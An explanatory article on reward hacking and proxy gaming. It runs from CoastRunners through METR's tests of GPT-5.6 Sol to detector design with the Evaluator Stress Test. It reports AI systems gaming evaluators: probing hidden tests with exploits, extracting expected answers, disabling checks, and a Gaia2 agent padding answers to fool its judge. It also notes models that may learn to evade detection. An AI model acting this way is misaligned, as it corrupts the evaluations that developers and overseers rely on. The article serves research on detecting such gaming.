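# Detecting proxy gaming with evaluator stress tests in reinforcement learning and language model alignment

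## What proxy gaming is and why a score alone cannot show it

Proxy gaming, more often called reward hacking, occurs when an AI system raises the score used to judge it without getting better at the task the score stands for. Developers can seldom specify or measure exactly what they want, so they train and test systems against a substitute, such as points in a game, a rating from another model, or a set of automatic checks. The substitute never matches the goal exactly, and training is a search for whatever raises the score. Researchers look for the resulting errors with an evaluator stress test, in which they change the scorer's input in a controlled way and compare the scores.

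*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case, in which OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well the program raced. Instead, the program learned to turn in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the program scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

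Nearly ten years later, the research organisation METR (2026) ran into the same difficulty when it tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR summarises performance on these tasks as a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often took shortcuts. In one task it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more of this behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software.

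METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated the cheating attempts in the same set of runs. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but this left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

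Other models besides GPT-5.6 Sol also cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety puts the probability of cheating at 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and at 75% or more for versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. These rates may not hold in other set-ups, because METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can also change how often a model cheats.

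### The true objective, the proxy and the evaluator

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) uses H for the true objective, which is what the designer or user wants, and J for the proxy, the measurable score that training raises in place of H. In CoastRunners, H was racing well and J was the points total. Researchers can often measure H in a game by whether the player completed the task, but for written answers they usually ask people which answer they prefer. The evaluator is whatever produces J, and the policy is the rule being trained, which picks an action in each situation or an output for each prompt.

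Evaluators come in several kinds, and each belongs to a somewhat different way of training.

In classical reinforcement learning, a policy acts step by step in an environment such as a game or a physics simulator, and a reward function, usually a formula or program that someone wrote by hand, returns a number for what happened. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Designers often add small rewards along the way, because a policy that gets no reward until the finish line has little to learn from. DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to show the danger of these added rewards, since rewarding it for hitting blocks along the track made going round in circles the optimal policy. "Potential-based" rewards avoid this problem because, roughly, they add reward for moving forward and subtract the same amount for moving back, so a closed loop gains nothing.

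Language models mostly have no such formula to work from, since nobody can write one for a helpful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. A common version sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The policy then trains to maximise

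average r(y) − β · KL(policy, reference model),

where y is an output, KL measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the price of moving. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It works on the pairs themselves and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, again with a reference model as the baseline. The proxy has not gone away under DPO: it now sits in the preference data. Developers can also replace the human graders with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade outputs. This is cheaper, but as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out, the policy then trains towards one model's approximation of human values and inherits that model's blind spots.

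For mathematics and code, models can also be trained on answers that a verifier can check. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct, for instance by running tests on submitted code. Wang and colleagues argue that a verifier that checks only the final answer encourages guessing and fabricated reasoning, because it does not check the reasoning behind the answer. Some developers respond by using a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning separately, but this is another evaluator that makes errors.

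### What counts as gaming and what does not

Akter and colleagues define proxy gaming as a systematic increase in the expected value of J without a corresponding increase in the expected value of H. The expected value is the average over the outputs that a policy produces, so a single lucky answer does not count as proxy gaming.

Real improvement raises both H and J. A boat that takes its corners better may hit more targets and also finish sooner. An incompetent boat that runs aground near the start has a low H and a low J, so the score correctly reflects the failure. Random evaluator error can raise J without changing H. For example, an LLM judge may give the same essay a seven one day and an eight the next, but such errors tend to cancel over many essays. If the judge reliably adds a point for bullet points, the errors don't cancel, and a policy can learn to use bullet points to raise its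 score.

Real training runs are harder to sort than this suggests. A policy may learn to write summaries that are both better and longer, with both changes raising the judge's score, and the definition does not settle how large a rise in H would "match" a given rise in J when the two have different scales. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, reserving "reward hacking" for optimisation that raises the proxy while degrading the true objective, which is close to the sense in formal work on when a proxy is hackable. Under the wider definition, a padded answer that is no worse than its predecessor but scores higher also counts as gaming. The wider definition suits detection better, since developers want to find out that the score has stopped tracking quality before quality begins to fall.

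Proxy gaming need not be intentional. According to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, a solution that violates the evaluator's intent undermines the validity of an evaluation whether or not the model understood that it was doing so. CAISI uses "reward hacking" for behavior in training and "cheating" for similar behavior by a finished model in a test. It divides cheating into two types. In solution contamination, the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, as when a coding agent looks up a later version of the software it is supposed to repair. In grader gaming, the model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, for example by disabling the checks inside a program or adding code that serves only to satisfy the tests. Both types raise J and leave H unchanged, and both make comparisons unfair to models that keep to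 the spirit of the task.

### Why the score is not enough

A detector that receives only the score J must give the same verdict on any two outputs with the same score. If one output deserves its score and the other got it through proxy gaming, the detector is wrong about one of them. Better statistics cannot fix this, because the detector's input doesn't include the difference between the two outputs.

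Akter and colleagues present two answers that an LLM judge scored almost equally, at 8.2 and 8.1 out of 10. Human raters gave the first 5.1 and the second 7.9. The first was repetitive but full of headers and bullet points, and the second was a clear, concise summary. Wang and colleagues similarly observe that in mathematics, a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a completely fabricated argument the same score.

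The circling boat scored more than anyone could by completing the course normally, so a person who knew that maximum could have suspected gaming from the score alone. But the maximum has to be learned from the game rather than the score, and in most tasks nobody knows it. A sudden jump in score is a good reason to look more closely, but a real breakthrough would also produce one.

A detector therefore needs at least one of three kinds of information besides the score: samples of the true objective, knowledge of what should not affect the score, or a record of how the system obtained its result. Many practical schemes combine them.

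The most direct way to detect proxy gaming is to sample H. Developers can check whether the boat crossed the finish line, or ask people to grade a few hundred answers that a judge has already scored and track whether the two sets of grades still move together as training continues. But H is slow and expensive to measure, which is why developers adopted the proxy in the first place. Human grades also only approximate H. People, like reward models, favor an authoritative tone and tidy formatting, and a hurried rater may miss an invented fact that a careful one would catch.

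If we know which features of an output should not affect its grade, we can test an evaluator by changing them, without collecting new human grades for every output. For example, turning a paragraph into a list should leave a grade for its content roughly the same, so a large change means the evaluator is also grading layout. Akter and colleagues' Evaluator Stress Test (EST) builds on comparisons of this kind. The same reasoning applies to whole evaluations. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models searching the internet for the answers to benchmark questions, and that performance fell by about 15% once Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many of the benchmarks. The site also hosts plenty of legitimate material, so the drop alone would only suggest cheating. This approach depends on someone thinking of the right thing to change. A false claim stated confidently may keep its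 high grade however it is reformatted, which makes it a stable exploit, meaning one whose inflated score survives the test.

A record of how a result came about can show whether proxy gaming occurred when the result alone cannot. Anyone who watches a replay of the boat sees the problem within seconds. For language models, the record is a transcript of commands, files and reasoning, but there are far too many transcripts for people to read. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI has other language models review them, using a list of known kinds of cheating and examples of what to include and exclude. Those reviewers are also evaluators, and they can miss things. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and wrote that it could be a bad sign if future models show much less visible misbehaviour, because they might have learned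 to evade detection.

### How to measure a detector

Any detector will miss some gaming and flag some outputs that aren't gaming. Suppose people have carefully labelled 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are gaming, and a detector produces the following counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaming | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, which in this table is 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of gaming cases that the detector flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Readers can easily confuse this rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 45 of 125, or 36%.

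The gap between 5% and 36% comes from the number of honest cases, and it widens as gaming becomes rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were gaming, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 50 honest ones. Precision would drop to about 14%. So precision measured on a test set where gaming is common is a poor guide to precision in a training run where it is rare.

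F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the table it is 0.71. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, which makes it harder for a detector to score well by flagging everything or almost nothing. This protection is weaker when gaming is more common. Flagging every output in the table would give an F1 of 0.18, but the same useless rule would give 0.67 in a set where half the outputs were gaming.

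These figures all depend on a threshold. Most detectors produce a number for each output, and someone has to decide how high that number must be for the output to be flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall but lets in more false positives. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen gaming case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. AUROC does not change merely because gaming becomes rarer, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, but for the same reason it does not show how many false alarms a developer would face at the threshold in use.

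All of these measures assume the labels are correct. When careful people disagree about whether an answer is gaming or just a bit long-winded, some of the detector's apparent errors come from the labels.

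## How optimisation turns an evaluator's errors into higher scores

Random errors in an evaluator cancel out on average unless someone uses the scores to choose between outputs. The highest-scoring output is more likely to be one that the evaluator overrated, and the overrating tends to grow with the number of outputs to choose from.

The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose n is 100 and each answer's score is J = H + E, where H is the answer's quality and E is the evaluator's error. Let H and E be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so J has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning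 answer's score averages about 3.5.

Only half of that is quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. With independent normal H and E that both average 0, an answer with score J has an expected quality of

J × Var(H) / (Var(H) + Var(E)).

Here quality and error each have a variance of 1, so the winner is about 1.8 better than the average answer and overrated by about 1.8. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, its variance is 4, and only a fifth of the winner's lead in score comes from quality. The winner then scores higher than before, at about 5.6 above average, but it is a worse answer, only 1.1 better than average.

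A developer who checked either evaluator on ordinary answers would find nothing alarming, because the average error is zero and J correlates with H at 0.71 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. The overrating appears only among the answers selected for their high scores.

Choosing from 10,000 answers instead of 100 raises the winner's J to about 5.4 and its H to about 2.7 in the first case. Gao and colleagues point out that H must rise with J if independent normal noise is the evaluator's only fault. The example therefore explains why an optimised system disappoints, but a system that gets worse must involve a different kind of error.

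### Errors with heavy tails

One possibility is that the evaluator occasionally makes an enormous error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a huge sum, it is usually because one of them is huge by itself. So if the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, an extremely high J almost always comes from an extreme error on an answer of ordinary quality.

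*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that selecting for high scores can then fail to improve quality at all. Under its assumptions, which include that quality is independent of the evaluator's error and has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected H of outputs above a score threshold returns to the average over all outputs as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

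More surprisingly, they show that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average J while its KL divergence from the reference model stays arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by copying the reference model almost all the time and very occasionally producing an output that the reward model greatly overrates. This is a problem for KL penalties, which developers use in the hope that the reward model stays accurate near the reference model.

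Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t³, and a policy behaves normally except that one in 100,000 of its answers has an error above a million. Those rare answers raise the average score by at least 10, but the KL divergence from normal behaviour is only about 0.0003 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Best-of-100 sampling has a KL divergence of about 3.6 nats. If the error followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 10 would require at least 50 nats.

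Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, by examining the scores they gave to tens of thousands of sampled texts. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed, although one plot of random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If a chat model used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time, it would move more than 13 nats from its starting point and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. They did not search every possible text, so they can't rule out worse errors. An evaluator with a bounded scale, such as a judge that grades from 1 to 10, cannot make unbounded errors.

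Light tails are enough for safety only if the errors are also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues show that, in that case, loosening the KL penalty lets H grow without limit, provided that H has no upper bound. Without independence the guarantee fails, even for an evaluator that is unbiased at every level of quality. For example, if an evaluator scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones, the top scores will go mostly to middling answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues think that errors do depend on quality in practice, and their best guess is that this dependence, rather than heavy tails, explains why H falls in experiments.

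### Which proxies can be gamed

The examples so far assume a particular pattern of errors. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a more general question: are there any imperfect proxies for which raising J can never lower H? They call a proxy and a true objective hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) < J(π′) and H(π) > H(π′),

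where J and H now stand for each policy's expected total. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may miss improvements, since H can rise while J stays level, but it never ranks two policies the wrong way round.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot cleans each room completely or not at all, because cleaning the unrewarded kitchen can at most make up for missing one of the other rooms.

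The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. One policy might clean the attic half the time and nothing else, so that J and H are both 0.5. Another might clean only the kitchen, so that J is 0 and H is 1. J and H then rank the two policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this always happens when every stochastic policy is allowed. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's reward multiplied by the expected number of times the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. We can therefore picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its discounted visit counts, and each reward function as an arrow pointing in the direction in which return rises fastest. Because action probabilities can change by any small amount, the points fill a solid region, and a small step from inside it can go in any direction.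 If the arrows for J and H point in different directions, some step raises J and lowers H.

Only two kinds of proxy are unhackable: a constant reward, which is useless for training because it gives no direction for improvement, and a reward that points in the same direction as the true one and so ranks all policies the same way. Restricting attention to policies that already score well on J, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because those sets also contain small solid regions. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the list of policies is finite.

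A reward is hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, but training may never find that pair. The definition also covers cases that nobody would worry about. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. Still, the theorem shows that a designer cannot make optimisation safe in every direction by carefully simplifying the true objective.

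Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider that standard too strict to describe real proxies. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective under behaviour they can already imagine. Their definition therefore starts from a base policy, such as normal human driving, and requires J and H to correlate positively over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for J achieves a lower H than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens with a policy that is optimal for J.

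One of their test cases is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. H is the negative of total commute time, and J is the average speed. The two are correlated when humans drive. But the trained cars learned to block the highway on-ramps, which let traffic already on the highway move freely and left everyone on the ramp waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop permanently on an on-ramp, so the correlation measured on their driving did not reveal the problem.

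Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for the true objective. The last column shows results with a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, explained below.

| Setting | Base policy | Trained on J alone | Trained on J with penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
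| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The penalty comes from a theorem about how far the correlation can be trusted. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and ΔH and ΔJ are the policy's gains over the base policy measured in the base policy's standard deviations, then

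ΔH ≥ (1/r) × (ΔJ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

χ² grows quickly when the policy visits situations that were rare under the base policy. A gain in J therefore guarantees a gain in H only while the policy mostly visits situations that were fairly common under the base policy. In the selection example with equal variances, the bound guarantees some improvement in H for the best of 10 answers but not for the best of 100. H still rises for the best of 100, so the bound is conservative, and losing the guarantee does not necessarily mean that the evaluator is being gamed.

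Laidlaw and colleagues recommend this penalty over the usual KL one because it penalises unfamiliar behaviour more steeply. They also apply it to the situations a policy reaches rather than to the actions it chooses in each. For example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step barely changes its actions, but it can push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For the language model, the advantage was small, with a true reward of 16.94 against 16.81 for KL.

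The best-of-100 answer doesn't count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because it is better than average, but it does under Akter and colleagues' wider definition, because half of its score is unearned.

### How the true score falls

Gao and colleagues measured this decline in language models. Because having people grade so many outputs would have been too expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective and called its output the gold score. They used this model to label comparisons between answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

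They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and its training data, and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising meanwhile. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep climb.

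Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it predicted the gold score for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so heavy optimisation against them did less harm to the gold score. More training data also helped. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to the policy producing outputs outside the range the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

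Gao and colleagues also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. A KL penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same effect. A given KL divergence can therefore correspond to different effects under different methods, which is a drawback when using it as an alarm.

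The same curve appears in methods that have no separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a simple quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

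In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four reinforcement learning environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability through model size, training time, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability and the true reward dropped sharply. Developers monitoring for gaming would find such a drop harder to anticipate than the peak of a smooth curve. By Skalse and colleagues' count, gaming occurred in five of the nine settings tested.

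The tasks may explain why these results differ from Gao and colleagues' smooth curves. Padding in a text can increase gradually, while a car either blocks the ramp or lets traffic through. This is only a plausible guess, because neither study tested both kinds of task.

Both studies are several years old, and the policies that Gao and colleagues trained were versions of GPT-3. More recent work supports the studies' general explanation better than it supports any particular curve. Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey also explains that strong optimisation moves a policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, and it applies this explanation to human feedback, AI judges and automatic verifiers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward as a weighted mix of true acceptability and a spurious feature. In one simple case of this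 model, RLHF lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward had looked predictive in training.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) returned to the benchmarks that Pan and colleagues introduced. It found that optimising a flawed reward function can produce a terrible policy even though correcting the function on only a few transitions (single steps from one state to the next) may be enough to restore good behaviour. Its method trains a policy on the flawed reward, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and learns a correction from them. The method matched or beat the alternatives tested and needed substantially fewer preferences.

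The gold score in the older curves is itself a reward model's output, so its fall doesn't reflect any flaws that the proxy and gold models share. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the larger reward model they used as the truth could also be gamed with enough optimisation. Gao and colleagues expected their curves to stop holding once policies could deliberately manipulate the evaluator, which their own models could not do. GPT-5.6 Sol's extraction of hidden answers in METR's tests is much closer to that kind of manipulation.

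### An agent that got empty answers past its judge

A recent training run at Meta shows this process in a modern agent. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, messages and a calendar. Its verifier checks each action that changes something in the simulation against a list of correct actions written by people. It requires an exact match for items such as an email's ID, and uses an LLM judge for free text, where many wordings are acceptable.

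Froger and colleagues also used the verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. In the search tasks, the only change a successful agent makes is to send the user its final answer, so the verdict depended heavily on the judge. The agent learned to fill that answer with increasingly complex code-like text, which contained no information for the user but overwhelmed the judge into marking it correct. Adding a check on the message's style, the same for every task, stopped this in later experiments.

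Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier by altering correct sequences of actions in ways that should or should not change the verdict, and checking that it responded properly. They note that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and may not resemble what an agent would do. When they compared the verifier with human labels on 450 recorded attempts, it agreed 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it passed were successful.

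Those figures are excellent, but Froger and colleagues don't say whether they are for the version the agent exploited or the repaired one. Even if they are for the exploited version, they are consistent with the exploit, because the 450 attempts came from running various models on the benchmark, while the padded answers came from a policy trained against the verifier.

### What this means for detection

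An evaluator's accuracy on ordinary outputs is an average over what an unoptimised policy tends to produce, and optimisation changes those outputs. Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers correctly and gives the remaining one, a bad answer, the highest possible score. A spot check of 100 answers will miss the flaw about nine times in ten. Best-of-1,000 sampling, however, will draw at least one such answer, and therefore select one, about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can go further, because once the policy has produced the bad answer, each update makes it more likely to produce it again.

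The outputs worth testing are therefore those with unusually high scores and those from policies already trained against the evaluator. Testing at several strengths of optimisation is better than testing at one, since the gap between J and H may be small for the best of 10 answers and large for the best of 1,000. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' comparison of an optimised policy with a reference policy similarly directs human attention to behaviour that the flawed reward encouraged. Where behaviour can change abruptly, finding no proxy gaming at one checkpoint (a saved state of the model) is weak evidence that there will be none at the next.

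A test that alters ordinary outputs can find a real weakness in an evaluator. Whether training will exploit that weakness has to be tested separately, because the policy must also be able to produce the outputs that trigger it.

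## How the Evaluator Stress Test scores a piece of text

The Evaluator Stress Test (EST) examines text that the policy produces during training. For each output, it separately measures how much the judge's score changes when the layout changes and when the wording changes. It combines the two measurements into a gaming score, G. A high G suggests that the judge's score is due to formatting.

### From an output to a gaming score

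The test starts with an output y and the judge's score for it, J(y). Akter and colleagues then make ten variants of the output. Five are format variants, which are meant to change the layout but keep the meaning, for example by turning a bulleted list into a paragraph. The other five are content variants, which are meant to change the wording but keep the layout. An automatic audit checks that each variant keeps the original meaning, and the judge scores the variants.

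The test then computes two average changes:

Δfmt = J(y) − average score of the format variants

Δcnt = J(y) − average score of the content variants

A positive number means that the original scored higher than its variants. The gaming score is

G = Δfmt / (Δfmt + Δcnt + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The test flags the output if G exceeds a threshold τ, which Akter and colleagues set at 0.6 after comparing results at several thresholds on outputs that people had labelled. If both changes are positive and ε is negligible, G exceeds 0.6 exactly when Δfmt is more than 1.5 times Δcnt.

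Suppose a judge scores an answer 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer's format variants get 0.70, 0.62, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.64, which average 0.64, so Δfmt is 0.16. Its content variants get 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.76 and 0.72, which average 0.74, so Δcnt is 0.06. G is 0.16/0.22, or 0.73, and the test flags the answer.

Multiplying every score by ten would leave G the same, apart from the effect of ε. This makes it easy to apply one threshold to judges with different scales, but it also means G doesn't measure how many points the layout was worth. The ten variants take about 0.8 seconds per output.

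Akter and colleagues also tried setting the threshold at the 90th percentile of G over the last 50 checkpoints, which requires no labelled data. If the distribution of G stays the same, this rule flags about one output in ten regardless of how much gaming occurs, if any.

### The two summaries

Akter and colleagues apply the test to the two summaries described earlier, which the judge scored almost equally although people much preferred the concise one. For the clear, concise summary, Δfmt is +0.08 and Δcnt is +0.15, so G is 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35. The test correctly does not flag this summary.

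For the repetitive summary full of headers and bullet points, Δfmt is +0.31 and Δcnt is −0.12. Δcnt is negative because the reworded copies scored higher on average than the original, which is plausible, since rewording may remove some of the repetition. G is 0.31/0.19, or about 1.6. The test correctly flags the summary, but this value is outside the range of 0 to 1 that Akter and colleagues give for G.

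G stays in that range only if neither change is negative. The table below keeps Δfmt at 0.31 and varies Δcnt, ignoring ε.

| Δcnt | G | Flagged at 0.6? |
|---:|---:|---|
| +0.15 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| −0.12 | 1.6 | Yes |
| −0.30 | 31 | Yes |
| −0.35 | −7.8 | No |

The output looks more suspicious in each successive row of the table, because it gains the same number of points from its layout but loses more points for its wording. G rises until its denominator drops below zero, at which point the test fails to flag the most suspicious output.

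Two easy repairs keep G in range. If we use the absolute values of the changes, the padded summary gets 0.31/0.43, or 0.72. If we replace negative changes with zero, it gets 1. The concise summary stays at 0.35 either way, so both repairs classify these two summaries correctly. However, they give different results for outputs whose score rises after reformatting.

### Which way the score moves

Δfmt, as defined above, is positive when reformatting lowers the score. But Akter and colleagues report in their results that format changes raised scores by 0.23, which would make Δfmt −0.23. If Δcnt were +0.10, G would be −0.23/−0.13, or about 1.8, and the test would flag an output whose original layout had lowered its score. If Δcnt were +0.40, G would be about −1.4 and the test would pass the output.

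The 0.23 may refer to the advantage of the original layout or to changes that added headers and bullets, or the actual calculation may ignore signs. These possibilities lead to different detectors. For example, an honest answer in plain paragraphs might score much higher when someone adds bullet points. The increase shows that the judge can be gamed with bullet points, but this answer did not game it. A version of G that ignores signs could still flag the answer, while one that replaces negative changes with zero would not.

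Averaging can also hide even strong sensitivity to format, because increases and decreases in score cancel out. If removing bullet points from an answer lowers its score by 0.2 and adding more raises it by 0.2, a set of variants with equal numbers of each would give a Δfmt of zero. The format variants therefore all need to change the layout in the same direction, away from whatever the policy may have learned to exploit.

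G is also unstable when both changes are close to zero. If Δfmt is 0.002 and Δcnt is 0.001, G is 0.67, even though the layout barely affects the score. Suppose neither layout nor wording affects the score, and the judge's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with the same variance. Both changes are then pure noise, but G still exceeds 0.6 for about 31% of such outputs if ε is negligible. Akter and colleagues report a much lower false-positive rate of 6.2%, so presumably rewording changed the scores of most honest outputs in their data more clearly, or ε was large enough to keep G low. A developer could avoid this problem by also requiring Δfmt to exceed a minimum number of points.

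### Checking that the meaning survived

A change in score means little if the variant also changed what the text says. For instance, turning a list into a paragraph might drop an item, which would justify a lower score. Akter and colleagues run two automatic checks for such cases.

The first check compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning. The audit requires the cosine of the angle between the original's embedding and the variant's to be above 0.85, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This check is weak by itself because contradictory sentences, such as "the drug reduced deaths" and "the drug did not reduce deaths", may have similar embeddings when they share a topic and almost all their words.

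The second check uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probability that one text entails another. The audit requires a probability above 0.7 in both directions, because a text that has lost half its facts may still follow from the original. The reverse check can catch the loss, since the original does not follow from the shortened text.

In Akter and colleagues' experiments, 94.2% of the format variants and 91.7% of the content variants passed the audits. Human judgments of equivalence on a sample of 100 reached 87% agreement, with a Cohen's κ of 0.82 (κ discounts agreement expected by chance). The audits missed shifts in meaning that human raters saw in 23 variants, or 2.6% of the total. In those cases, the correlation between G and the human labels for gaming was only 0.31.

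Stricter audits give fewer false alarms but miss more gaming.

| Audit | Minimum similarity | Minimum entailment | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak | 0.75 | 0.60 | 68.2% | 82.1% | 14.8% |
| Baseline | 0.85 | 0.70 | 74.2% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.85 | 80.1% | 71.3% | 3.1% |

A weak audit causes false alarms because it lets through format variants that have lost some content, and the test then counts the judge's justifiably lower score as sensitivity to layout. Recall may be lower under a strict audit because it probably favours variants that barely differ from the original, and such small changes may not be enough to expose an inflated score.

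However, the three rows may not cover the same outputs. The share of outputs that were gaming, calculated from each row's precision, recall and false-positive rate, is 28% for the weak audit, 18% for the baseline and 15% for the strict one. If stricter audits left more outputs without usable variants, some of the difference in recall could come from the different mix of outputs.

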